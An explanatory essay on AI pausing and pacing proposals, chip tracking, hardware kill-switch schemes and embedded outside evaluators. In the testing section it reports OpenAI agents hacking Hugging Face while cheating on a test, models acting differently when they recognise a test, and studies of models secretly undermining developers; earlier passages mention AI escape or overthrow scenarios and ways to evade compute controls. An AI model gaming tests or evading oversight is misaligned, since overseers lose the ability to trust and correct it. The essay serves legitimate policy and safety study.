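# Is it too late to steer AI toward distributed safety infrastructure? Political opposition and the time that remains

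## What the claim of being too late means

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because a system acts in ways its makers did not intend. Since 2023, a growing part of the debate has been about how fast companies should build more capable systems and who should check them as they do. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (Fortune, 2026). Two months later, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a plan for slowing down. The governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation,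 according to the November 2026 Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

Some people conclude from that refusal that it is too late. They think nobody can now redirect AI development because governments will block both a pause and any safety system that many parties share. Others answer that political opposition changes, that parts of such a system do not need government permission, and that nobody knows how much time is left. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because they use the same few words to mean different things.

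### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that train them. Training is the stage at which a model acquires its abilities, using very large amounts of computation. Running the finished model to answer a question, called inference, is a separate step that takes far less computation. The models that count as frontier change over time, so a law that defines them by a fixed amount of computing power will need regular revision. In a 2023 debate summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the example of a dividing line was the computing power used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In the autumn of 2026, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, gave OpenAI's Astra as an example of a frontier model.

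A pause is a halt to the training of more capable frontier models. It could apply to one company, one country, or all of them. Proposed lengths range from six months, which the signatories of an open letter requested in March 2023, to ten years, under a scheme that Nautilus described. In that scheme, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Everyone in the 2023 debate thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what "pause" meant or whether one was possible. A prohibition targets one kind of system rather than frontier training in general. Miotti (2026) called for one in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. The British MP Alex Sobel did too, and Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that his bill defines superintelligence as "a system that could disempower state authorities".

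Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* defines pacing more narrowly, as limits on what goes into development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. It excludes longer waits before a finished model's public release, because a company that delays a release can keep building the next model in private.

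Public discussion tends to lose these distinctions. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the July statement calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Yet one reply to Amodei, by Ramos, is headlined *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*.

Distributed safety infrastructure means safety functions spread over many independent parties and devices, so that no single company or government runs them all. The functions are testing models, monitoring their training, authorising what may run, and defending against attacks. The phrase covers several proposals by different people rather than one official plan. Amodei wants embedded evaluators, outside testers with standing access inside every frontier company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, wants the law to make developers post information about their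 training runs in a public database, where academics, auditors and rival companies could watch in real time. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, promotes what he calls d/acc, which Big Think spells out as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It means speeding up the technologies that protect people and preventing any one party from controlling them. The chips that can only run existing models also belong here, since their designers could build authorisation into the hardware by restricting it to approved models. The people behind these proposals are not a united group, since the chip scheme is a pause and Amodei opposes pausing.

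"Decentralized AI" is a related term but a poor synonym for distributed safety infrastructure. The Institute for Decentralized AI itself calls it an overloaded term that most people use to mean AI on a blockchain. Distributing AI also differs from distributing the means of checking it. A developer who publishes a model's trained parameters (an open-weight model) distributes the capability and can no longer withdraw it.

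The usual alternatives are safety run by one laboratory and safety run by one state. When a laboratory runs it, the company that trains and sells a model also chooses the tests and decides when the results are good enough. Ramos objects that companies should not be the only ones judging the risks of products they sell. She extends the objection to a standards body that Demis Hassabis, until recently head of Google DeepMind, has been developing. A body with many members can still lack independence, and she expects AI companies to have too much influence over how this one operates and who pays for it.

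A single state agency would have the authority that a laboratory's critics lack, but whoever controls it might never give up that power. *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that many people will reject any proposal that gives governments such power over AI. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, concedes that central control for the sake of safety has a lasting appeal to some people. He adds that decentralisation alone does not solve the problem, because when attack is easier than defence, somebody can pose as the protector and stay in power permanently.

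### Three senses of "too late"

Sometimes "too late" means that no human decision can bring AI back under control. Evidence for this claim has to be technical. One example would be an AI system that kept itself running on machines nobody could find or switch off. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a weaker claim in November 2026. NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* reported her saying that AI systems can run on computing power outside US jurisdiction, or fully autonomously, so no single kill switch will fix everything, but that emergency overrides at different layers would still help with some problems.

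Even very worried people mostly don't say that the point has passed. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer warned that month that humanity is approaching it. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying, "My gut is that we're still in control." *Stop AI Now*, another LessWrong essay, raises the possibility that a dangerous AI has already escaped, but gives no evidence of one. The point has plainly passed on narrower matters, since nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

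Many people also make a political claim, that those with the power to act had their chance and will not get another. Judging this claim requires knowing which officials and voters refused, why they refused, and what has changed such minds before. A refusal today is weak evidence by itself, because governments, unlike an escaped AI system, can be persuaded to change course. Greg Jensen, chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, told Bloomberg in September 2026 that history suggests nothing will happen "until the AI starts killing people". Hinton likewise thinks that regulation may need a serious incident first, and compares such an incident to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. Both men are pessimistic, but they predict late action, which is compatible with a chance still to come.

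The remaining sense is a matter of arithmetic. A measure may be possible and even popular, and still take longer to put in place than the time left. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Here the evidence consists of two durations for each measure. Its lead time is the time from deciding on it to having it in force: a political delay *P* plus a building time *B*. Its deadline is the point after which it can no longer change the outcome, a time *T* from now. The measure comes too late if

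*P* + *B* > *T*.

As an illustration with invented figures, if companies needed two months to agree to outside testers and four more to put them in place, they would meet a deadline a year away. A treaty that took two years to negotiate and one to implement would miss that deadline, and even one two years away. *Stop AI Now* lists the political steps that would delay a worldwide halt: the US government decides to stop, it agrees with China on how to do it, and the rest of the world joins.

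Neither side of the inequality is fixed. Building can start before the politicians finish, so the two delays can overlap. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei recommending something close to this, that companies set standards voluntarily "in parallel with the regulatory route". A slowdown also pushes the deadline back. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", and Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues for slowing down now, until institutions exist that could slow AI more sharply later. A modest early measure can therefore leave enough time for a slower one that would otherwise come too late.

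### The pessimist's argument

The case for giving up draws on the political and the arithmetical senses together. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Little time is left before the deadline.
2. The measures that would matter need the consent of governments.
3. Governments will refuse.
4. Their refusal will last until the deadline.
5. So the attempt to steer AI toward distributed safety infrastructure fails.

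People who say it is too late seldom state their whole argument. In mid-September 2026, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Amodei's rivals had backed Amodei's plan, but that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, whose consent he thought it needed, had turned it down. "So I guess it ain't happening," he wrote. His conclusion assumes that they will keep refusing, which he does not state. By August 2026, a reader commenting on *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* had made a more sweeping claim, that dangerous AI "may be an inevitable byproduct of our society existing in the first place".

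The shortness of time matters less to the argument than it seems to. If every useful measure needs governments' consent, and they withhold it until the deadline, the attempt fails whether the deadline is one year away or thirty. A near deadline matters because governments don't have to keep refusing for as long. The pessimist's case is also stronger than its usual wording suggests, because governments only have to refuse until too little time remains to build. If a monitoring system takes eighteen months to build and the deadline is two years away, a refusal of just over six months is enough to prevent it from being finished in time.

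Each premise could be refuted in a different way. Evidence that the deadline for some important measure is years away, or that pacing can delay it that long, would refute the claim that little time is left. When Christiano warned in late 2026 of AI systems trying to overthrow a government "as early as next year", he was giving the earliest date he takes seriously, which may be well before the most likely one.

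The premise about consent fails if companies, researchers or private citizens can set up an important safety function without asking a government. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November 2026, by its own choice, and Big Think presents Buterin's framework as not needing to wait for public trust in institutions to recover. But Kokotajlo's database depends on a legal duty to report, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination among companies will require government support. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus among AI developers that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. The number of governments that must agree also matters, and ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate by itself and probably keep its lead over China.

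To refute the prediction that governments will refuse limits, one would have to find governments accepting actual limits, whatever their leaders say about slowdowns. Fortune's report that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls is at least a hint of this. Since the claim is that refusal will last, the relevant finding would be that this kind of opposition has given way, or is giving way, early enough to leave time to build the infrastructure. Jensen's prediction, for instance, refutes the pessimist's claim only if the disaster he expects comes early enough and leaves people able to respond.

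### Unlikely or inevitable, and blocked for whom

Every step of the argument that it is too late can be probable without the outcome being settled. Suppose a reader thinks it 80 per cent likely that every measure that matters needs consent, 80 per cent likely that governments refuse if so, and 80 per cent likely that, if they do, they refuse for long enough. These figures are invented, but they put the chance that all three hold at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. The chance of success is lower than the remaining 49 per cent, because a safety system can also fail for technical reasons. Trying would be pointless if failure were certain, but even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe may justify a great effort.

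Whether it is too late also depends on the measure proposed. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes the standard objection to a pause, that there is "little hope" of sustaining one while the United States and China each fear falling behind. The article rejects this objection. Even if the objection is right, a pause depends on every major developer complying, so one powerful refusal can undo it, whereas a system of many parts can lose one without necessarily losing the others. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is the clearest example of this distinction. It calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes legislation for testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

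The parts that survive political opposition may, however, be the weaker ones. Kokotajlo says that if something frightening showed up in his public database, anyone could point it out "and start a conversation about it online". That would be a real gain over secrecy, but someone with the authority to stop a training run would still have to act.

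## Safety checks on chips and training runs

Anyone who wants the power to stop a training run can start with the chips. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Some regulatory proposals set 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for closer scrutiny. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip at full speed would need more than 300 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand would need about twelve days. A frontier developer therefore has to obtain thousands of specialised chips, connect them and find the electricity to run them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts, which is about as much as 80,000 households use.

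Few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, so regulators can control access to chips more easily than access to algorithms or data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) favors limiting computing power over relying on tests of dangerous abilities, because tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations, so the paper proposes that an expert panel revise the limit whenever a model matches earlier test scores with less computing power.

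### Chip location checks

The mildest proposal would only establish where a chip is. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research centre, warned her that such estimates are very uncertain because they start from detected smuggling. The smuggling matters beyond export policy because no government can enforce a limit on training if it doesn't know where the chips are.

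Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five ways of locating a chip after its sale: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and electronic positioning. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification, a kind of electronic positioning, met all four standards.

In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal, the chip answers, and the server times the round trip. If the signal travels at speed *v* and the round trip takes time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

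*d* ≤ *vt*/2.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies to a server within ten milliseconds is within 1,000 kilometres of it. Using several servers in different places narrows the area further. A slow network or a deliberate delay can make a chip look further away than it is, but not nearer. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is where its owner says, while a slow one is only a reason for an inspector to look. The reply also needs that particular chip's cryptographic signature, or another machine could answer in its place.

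Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that, according to CSET, location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building. The CSET team also compared costs in more than ten million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The team still wants inspectors to follow up on suspicious results.

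The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced AI chips that American companies export. The original text gives the commerce secretary 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement. In June 2026, the Michigan congressman Huizenga offered a version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* that begins more slowly, with an assessment of possible mechanisms and a report to Congress. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill accepts site inspections, company statements, or pings. The choice of method matters because a company that has diverted its chips could falsify its statement.

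CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the bill that excludes consumer hardware, forbids features that could disable a chip without due process, and postpones stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, until officials have studied them. In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed.

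Nvidia already offers its customers something close to what the bill demands. Its Fleet Intelligence tool is an open-source program that customers install on their servers, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program sends data from the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It supports the company's three latest generations of AI chips, and the two newest can also prove cryptographically that their components are genuine and their configuration is unaltered.

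On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for refusing. The company has not given a starting date either. The chips already covered belong to customers who agreed to install the program, and they amount to less than a quarter of the number smugglers may have taken into China in two years.

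The chip industry says location checks may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in 2024 *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, had already found that software alone could verify a chip's location fairly cheaply. In 2025 Bill Foster, a congressman who once designed chips as a physicist, told Reuters that Nvidia's products already contained much of the necessary technology, and independent experts agreed. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says that working prototypes run on H100 chips, and *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions demonstrations on the same hardware. Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing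 in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked about his account.

The demonstrations show that the checks can be built, which critics had disputed. They provide less evidence of how well the checks would work worldwide against well-funded smugglers, and the trade associations want proof of that before any law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety replies that this demand is a catch-22, because the same associations oppose the deployment that would supply the proof.

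A more lasting objection is that a chip's location is weak evidence of who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might serve an American company's customers in the region or be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A company can also rent chips in another country without importing any, and the US Commerce Department tried to close this gap with new rules on remote access in November 2026.

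Location checks are also not yet distributed, because Nvidia collects the data, its customers present them to the Commerce Department, and no outside party has a say. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes Nvidia's resistance to fear that foreign customers would stop trusting its products. An international body that ran the trusted servers and published its methods might ease that fear, but the American bill is meant to enforce American export rules.

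### Buterin's soft pause

In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin proposed a way to switch chips off, as a fallback for a world in which AI is dangerous and perhaps five years away. His first choice was liability, which would make people pay for the damage their AI does. If that proved too weak, he wanted the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment, so that people could prepare.

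Manufacturers would build a small trusted chip into all new industrial-scale AI hardware. Once a week, three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, would each issue a digital signature. The chip would let the hardware run for another week only if it found all three signatures.

The signatures would cover every device or none because the message the three bodies sign would not name a device. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone can check with a matching public key. In an ordinary licensing scheme the message names a device, so the authority can sign for its allies' chips and refuse its rivals'. Buterin's message would amount to "AI hardware may run this week", so a signature on it would work on every machine that receives it. The three bodies might still pass the signatures privately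 to a favoured user while everyone else's hardware stopped. Buterin's optional extra addresses this by having the trusted chip require proof that the signatures have appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can read.

Buterin wants this all-or-nothing design because he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments tend to exempt their own forces from safety rules. Because the signature doesn't specify a device, it can't exempt any, as a legal order to shut down could. The design also treats all countries alike. Buterin contrasts this with export controls, which assume that one side is trustworthy and the other is not.

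Requiring all three signatures lets any one body start a pause, even if the other two oppose it. It also makes accidental stoppages more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each body failed to sign in one week out of a hundred because of a technical fault or an internal quarrel. All three signatures would then arrive in 0.99³, or about 97 per cent, of weeks, and the world's industrial AI hardware would stop about three times every two years for no good reason. Requiring only two of the three signatures would avoid most of these stoppages, but no body could then call a halt alone.

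A stoppage would affect much more than frontier training, because the trusted chip wouldn't distinguish between training a dangerous model and running an ordinary one for a hospital or a bank. Both would stop. Buterin correctly argues that the ability to pause places little burden on developers until somebody uses it, but the disruption from using it might make the three bodies hesitate until very late.

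Buterin leaves consumer hardware out of the scheme to avoid putting spy chips and kill switches in people's laptops. He expects the nuisance of fetching a signature every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumer hardware. He also calls the pause a stopgap, since a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today.

The cryptography is well understood, but it is harder to build a trusted chip that its owner can't bypass. The scheme also wouldn't cover hardware already in use. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and nobody scrapped an old chip, new chips would take about three years and four months to reach 90 per cent of the total, and nearly seven years to reach 99 per cent. No international body holds such keys today.

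A national version may arrive sooner. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before going online. His scheme and Buterin's could use much the same hardware, but Foster's would let an authority choose which chips to license.

### The Compute Pause Button

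Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works with the campaign group PauseAI, combine many such measures in a plan they call the Compute Pause Button, which would halt every training run above an agreed number of operations. The plan has three "intervention points", all of which they consider necessary. Technical measures build limits into the hardware. Traceability measures track the chips, their users, and the equipment that makes the chips. Regulatory measures give the plan legal force through export controls and quotas on chip production.

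Each part needs someone to write a rule, someone to enforce it and someone to check the result. The authors compare this to income tax, where the law defines taxable income, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors later check for cheating. Similarly, an international body might set a ceiling on training, the hardware might block training beyond it, and inspectors might examine the hardware's records.

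The most ambitious technical measure is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that monitored every instruction and data transfer. The second processor would count operations and attach a kind of receipt to each intermediate result. Adding up the receipts behind a finished model would give the total computing power used to make it, even if the owner had split the training run into smaller ones. A simple counter on each chip can't measure that total for a split run. The hardware could also halt a run that was about to pass its limit. A company could use the receipts to prove that it had kept to the limit without revealing its trade secrets, and rival countries might accept this form of verification.

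FlexHEGs remain a concept. The measures that could come sooner are easier to defeat, as the estimates that Al Ramiah and colleagues collected in 2025 show:

| Measure | What it stops | Who decides | Research still needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on operations in sealed hardware | Training runs above the ceiling | An international or multilateral body that sets the ceiling and certifies the hardware | Several years | Requires redesigned or refitted chips |
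| Offline licence | Further use of a chip that has spent its allowance of operations | A national regulator or a treaty body | Up to a year, with changes to the chip's built-in software | Skilled owners may tamper with the software or forge licences |
| Limits on connecting chips | Large clusters | Regulators, through rules for chipmakers and data centres | Under a year | New training methods need much less communication between chips |
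| Model locking | Release or transfer of a trained model | Whoever holds the decryption keys | One to five years | The developer can still misuse the model internally |

The offline licence is closest to Buterin's scheme. Each chip receives a limited allowance of operations and needs a new licence when it has used them up. The licence can arrive on a physical storage device, so the method also works for chips without an internet connection. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Intel's On Demand service, which activates features on processors after their sale, as a commercial precedent. The service shows that a manufacturer can control a chip's functions remotely, but Intel's customers want the features they pay for, while a company evading a pause would try to break the control.

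Whether the plan counts as distributed safety infrastructure depends on who would hold the keys, which is not settled. If a single regulator issued the licences, it could use them against competitors or political enemies. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two remedies. Several parties could each hold part of the key to a locked model, so that none could release it alone. Open-source designs for the secure hardware would also let every country check it for hidden features.

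The proposal for safety checks on chips and training runs does not assume that the technology or the institutions are ready. In late 2026, traceability is the part furthest along, thanks to Fleet Intelligence and the possible passage of the Chip Security Act. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by Avellar, also describes several verification methods that policymakers could put in place in about a year. All of these measures locate chips or check on their owners, but none can interrupt a training run, so a government that wanted an immediate pause would have to order companies to stop and then send people to check that they had.

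### A public register of training runs

Daniel Kokotajlo's proposed public database of training runs would need no new chips or secret keys. Setting it up would be quick once the law required developers to report their runs, but it would include only the runs they reported, so someone would still have to find the others.

Knowing how many chips a company has would help. If it owns *N* chips, each able to perform *r* operations a second, then over a time *t* it can't have performed more than

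*N* × *r* × *t*

operations. An auditor could compare this maximum with the company's declared training runs and its other declared work. Take a company with 100,000 chips of the H100's speed. In thirty days they could perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. A hidden run of 10²⁵ operations would use only 4 per cent of that, and an auditor could easily mistake it for idle time or repairs. A hidden run of 10²⁶ would use nearly 40 per cent and be much harder to explain away. A register with an independent count of chips could therefore expose large omissions, while smaller ones would call for detailed computer logs or hardware receipts.

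The register and the location checks depend on each other, because an auditor who doesn't know about 50,000 smuggled chips will set the maximum too low and miss whatever those chips are training. To close this gap, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry of every high-performance chip that factories produce, with a record of each later owner. Cloud companies would also have to identify customers who rent computing power on a large scale. But in mid-2025 Kryś and colleagues judged that work on identifying such customers and monitoring what they run was moving too slowly.

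### Training spread over many sites

All these measures are easier to apply when a training run takes place in one large building owned by one company. Kryś and colleagues examined runs that are spread across many locations. They use "distributed training" for runs in which one company coordinates several distant data centres, and "decentralised training" for runs in which many people contribute their own hardware and no central party is in charge. Both differ from distributed safety infrastructure, which spreads out the safety checks rather than the training.

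Both methods rely on data parallelism. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the data, then combines its changes with those of the other groups. Traditionally the groups had to combine changes so often that they needed very fast connections inside one building. Newer algorithms let them train separately for much longer, often cutting communication by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough.

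Large companies already train across several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, largely because enough electricity is hard to find in one place. Splitting a run across sites makes it harder to spot from the outside, but regulators can still question its owner, and the chips are in large data centres.

Decentralised training threatens the choke point more directly, although on a much smaller scale. By mid-2025 two startups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. These models scored worse than others of similar size. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A 10-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens would need 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the 10²⁵ threshold in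 some proposals. By mid-2025 the leading startups had raised about $145 million, and they aimed to match OpenAI's o3, a leading model of the time, by the end of that year. This information is more than a year old, and the field has probably moved on.

No training system was fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote. In such a system, participants could join without approval and check one another's work cryptographically, and the run would continue if some dropped out. There would be no obvious person to hold responsible and no single place from which to shut the run down.

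A developer might also split a large run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a harmless-looking part. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring" and are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. To detect it, the cloud companies would have to share information.

Kryś and colleagues nevertheless thought controls on computing power still had a purpose, and they expected export controls to stay relevant for the foreseeable future. The new algorithms reduce how much the chips must communicate, but training a large model still takes as many operations as before, so the companies with the most chips keep their lead. Those companies can also adopt any improvement that the startups discover. The researchers saw benefits in decentralised training as well, since it could keep a few companies from controlling the most capable models.

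Spreading out a training run weakens some safety measures more than others. Limits on connecting chips are weakened most, because they are based on the assumption that training needs a large, tightly connected cluster. The public register would no longer have a single developer whom the law could require to report, although a project that recruits strangers over the internet can hardly stay secret. Location checks would still find each chip but would not detect a run that used only chips in permitted places. Buterin's signatures would be the hardest measure to evade by splitting a run, because every covered chip needs them wherever it is. Developers could avoid them by using hardware that the signatures don't cover, such as older chips and consumer graphics cards. Kryś and colleagues did not determine how much computing power people could pool from such cards, which would supply much of the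 computing power still in use during a soft pause.

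## Outside testing, limits on AI agents, and public defences

Controls on chips can show how much computing power a company uses, but finding out whether its model will deceive people or break into their computers requires testing the model. Until 2026, outsiders mostly tested models around the time of release or read what the company had written about its own tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside laboratories early versions of the model to test for deception and hacking ability, among other things. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. For one review, it read five passages Anthropic had cut from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

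An accident in July 2026 exposed the weakness of this approach. OpenAI's AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody could have caught this by testing the finished model, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst accidents may happen while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

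### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, in the negotiations that followed, both companies were as of 5 October still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports.

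Anthropic improved its terms within days. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question those without revealing the redacted material.

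Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at that level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

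OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what they may receive, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. Each assessor gets only what OpenAI agrees its task needs, however, and the tasks are narrow:

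| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data or model architecture; narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI pre-approves the staff for interviews |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One run at first; narrower than METR had proposed |
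| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The assessors are frank about these limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly what its team of six could not examine.

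Critics said OpenAI had broken its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read employees' Slack conversations. Those conversations could alert an outsider to problems nobody had thought to ask about. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen assessors' access over time.

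That answer may prove sincere, since Transluce and OpenAI already plan a longer assessment in early 2027. For now, Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its pledge. It has also shown how quickly a company can act when it wants to, since METR's team was at work about a month after Amodei's essay.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach shows what standing access could add. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, first planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They made three visits totalling six days, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps. A resident team could have kept asking, but it would still have had too much to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said the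 agents' reports often missed key details or were wrong.

### How independent audits differ

A periodic auditor, unlike an embedded evaluator, visits at set intervals, checks the company's conduct against a standard written by someone else, and publishes an opinion. The standard allows comparison between companies, and the company can't negotiate it away. But an auditor who visits once a year may miss a training run that starts and finishes between visits. US bank supervision uses both methods. Regulators keep resident examiners in the largest banks, and outside accountants audit the annual accounts.

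Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes bringing some of the discipline of auditing inside AI companies. The developer would make a specific safety claim, and evaluators would try to verify or disprove it. One claim Apollo Research will examine at OpenAI is that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' controls. Because such a claim can be shown to be false, it gives the public more to hold the company to than a general promise to look at safety.

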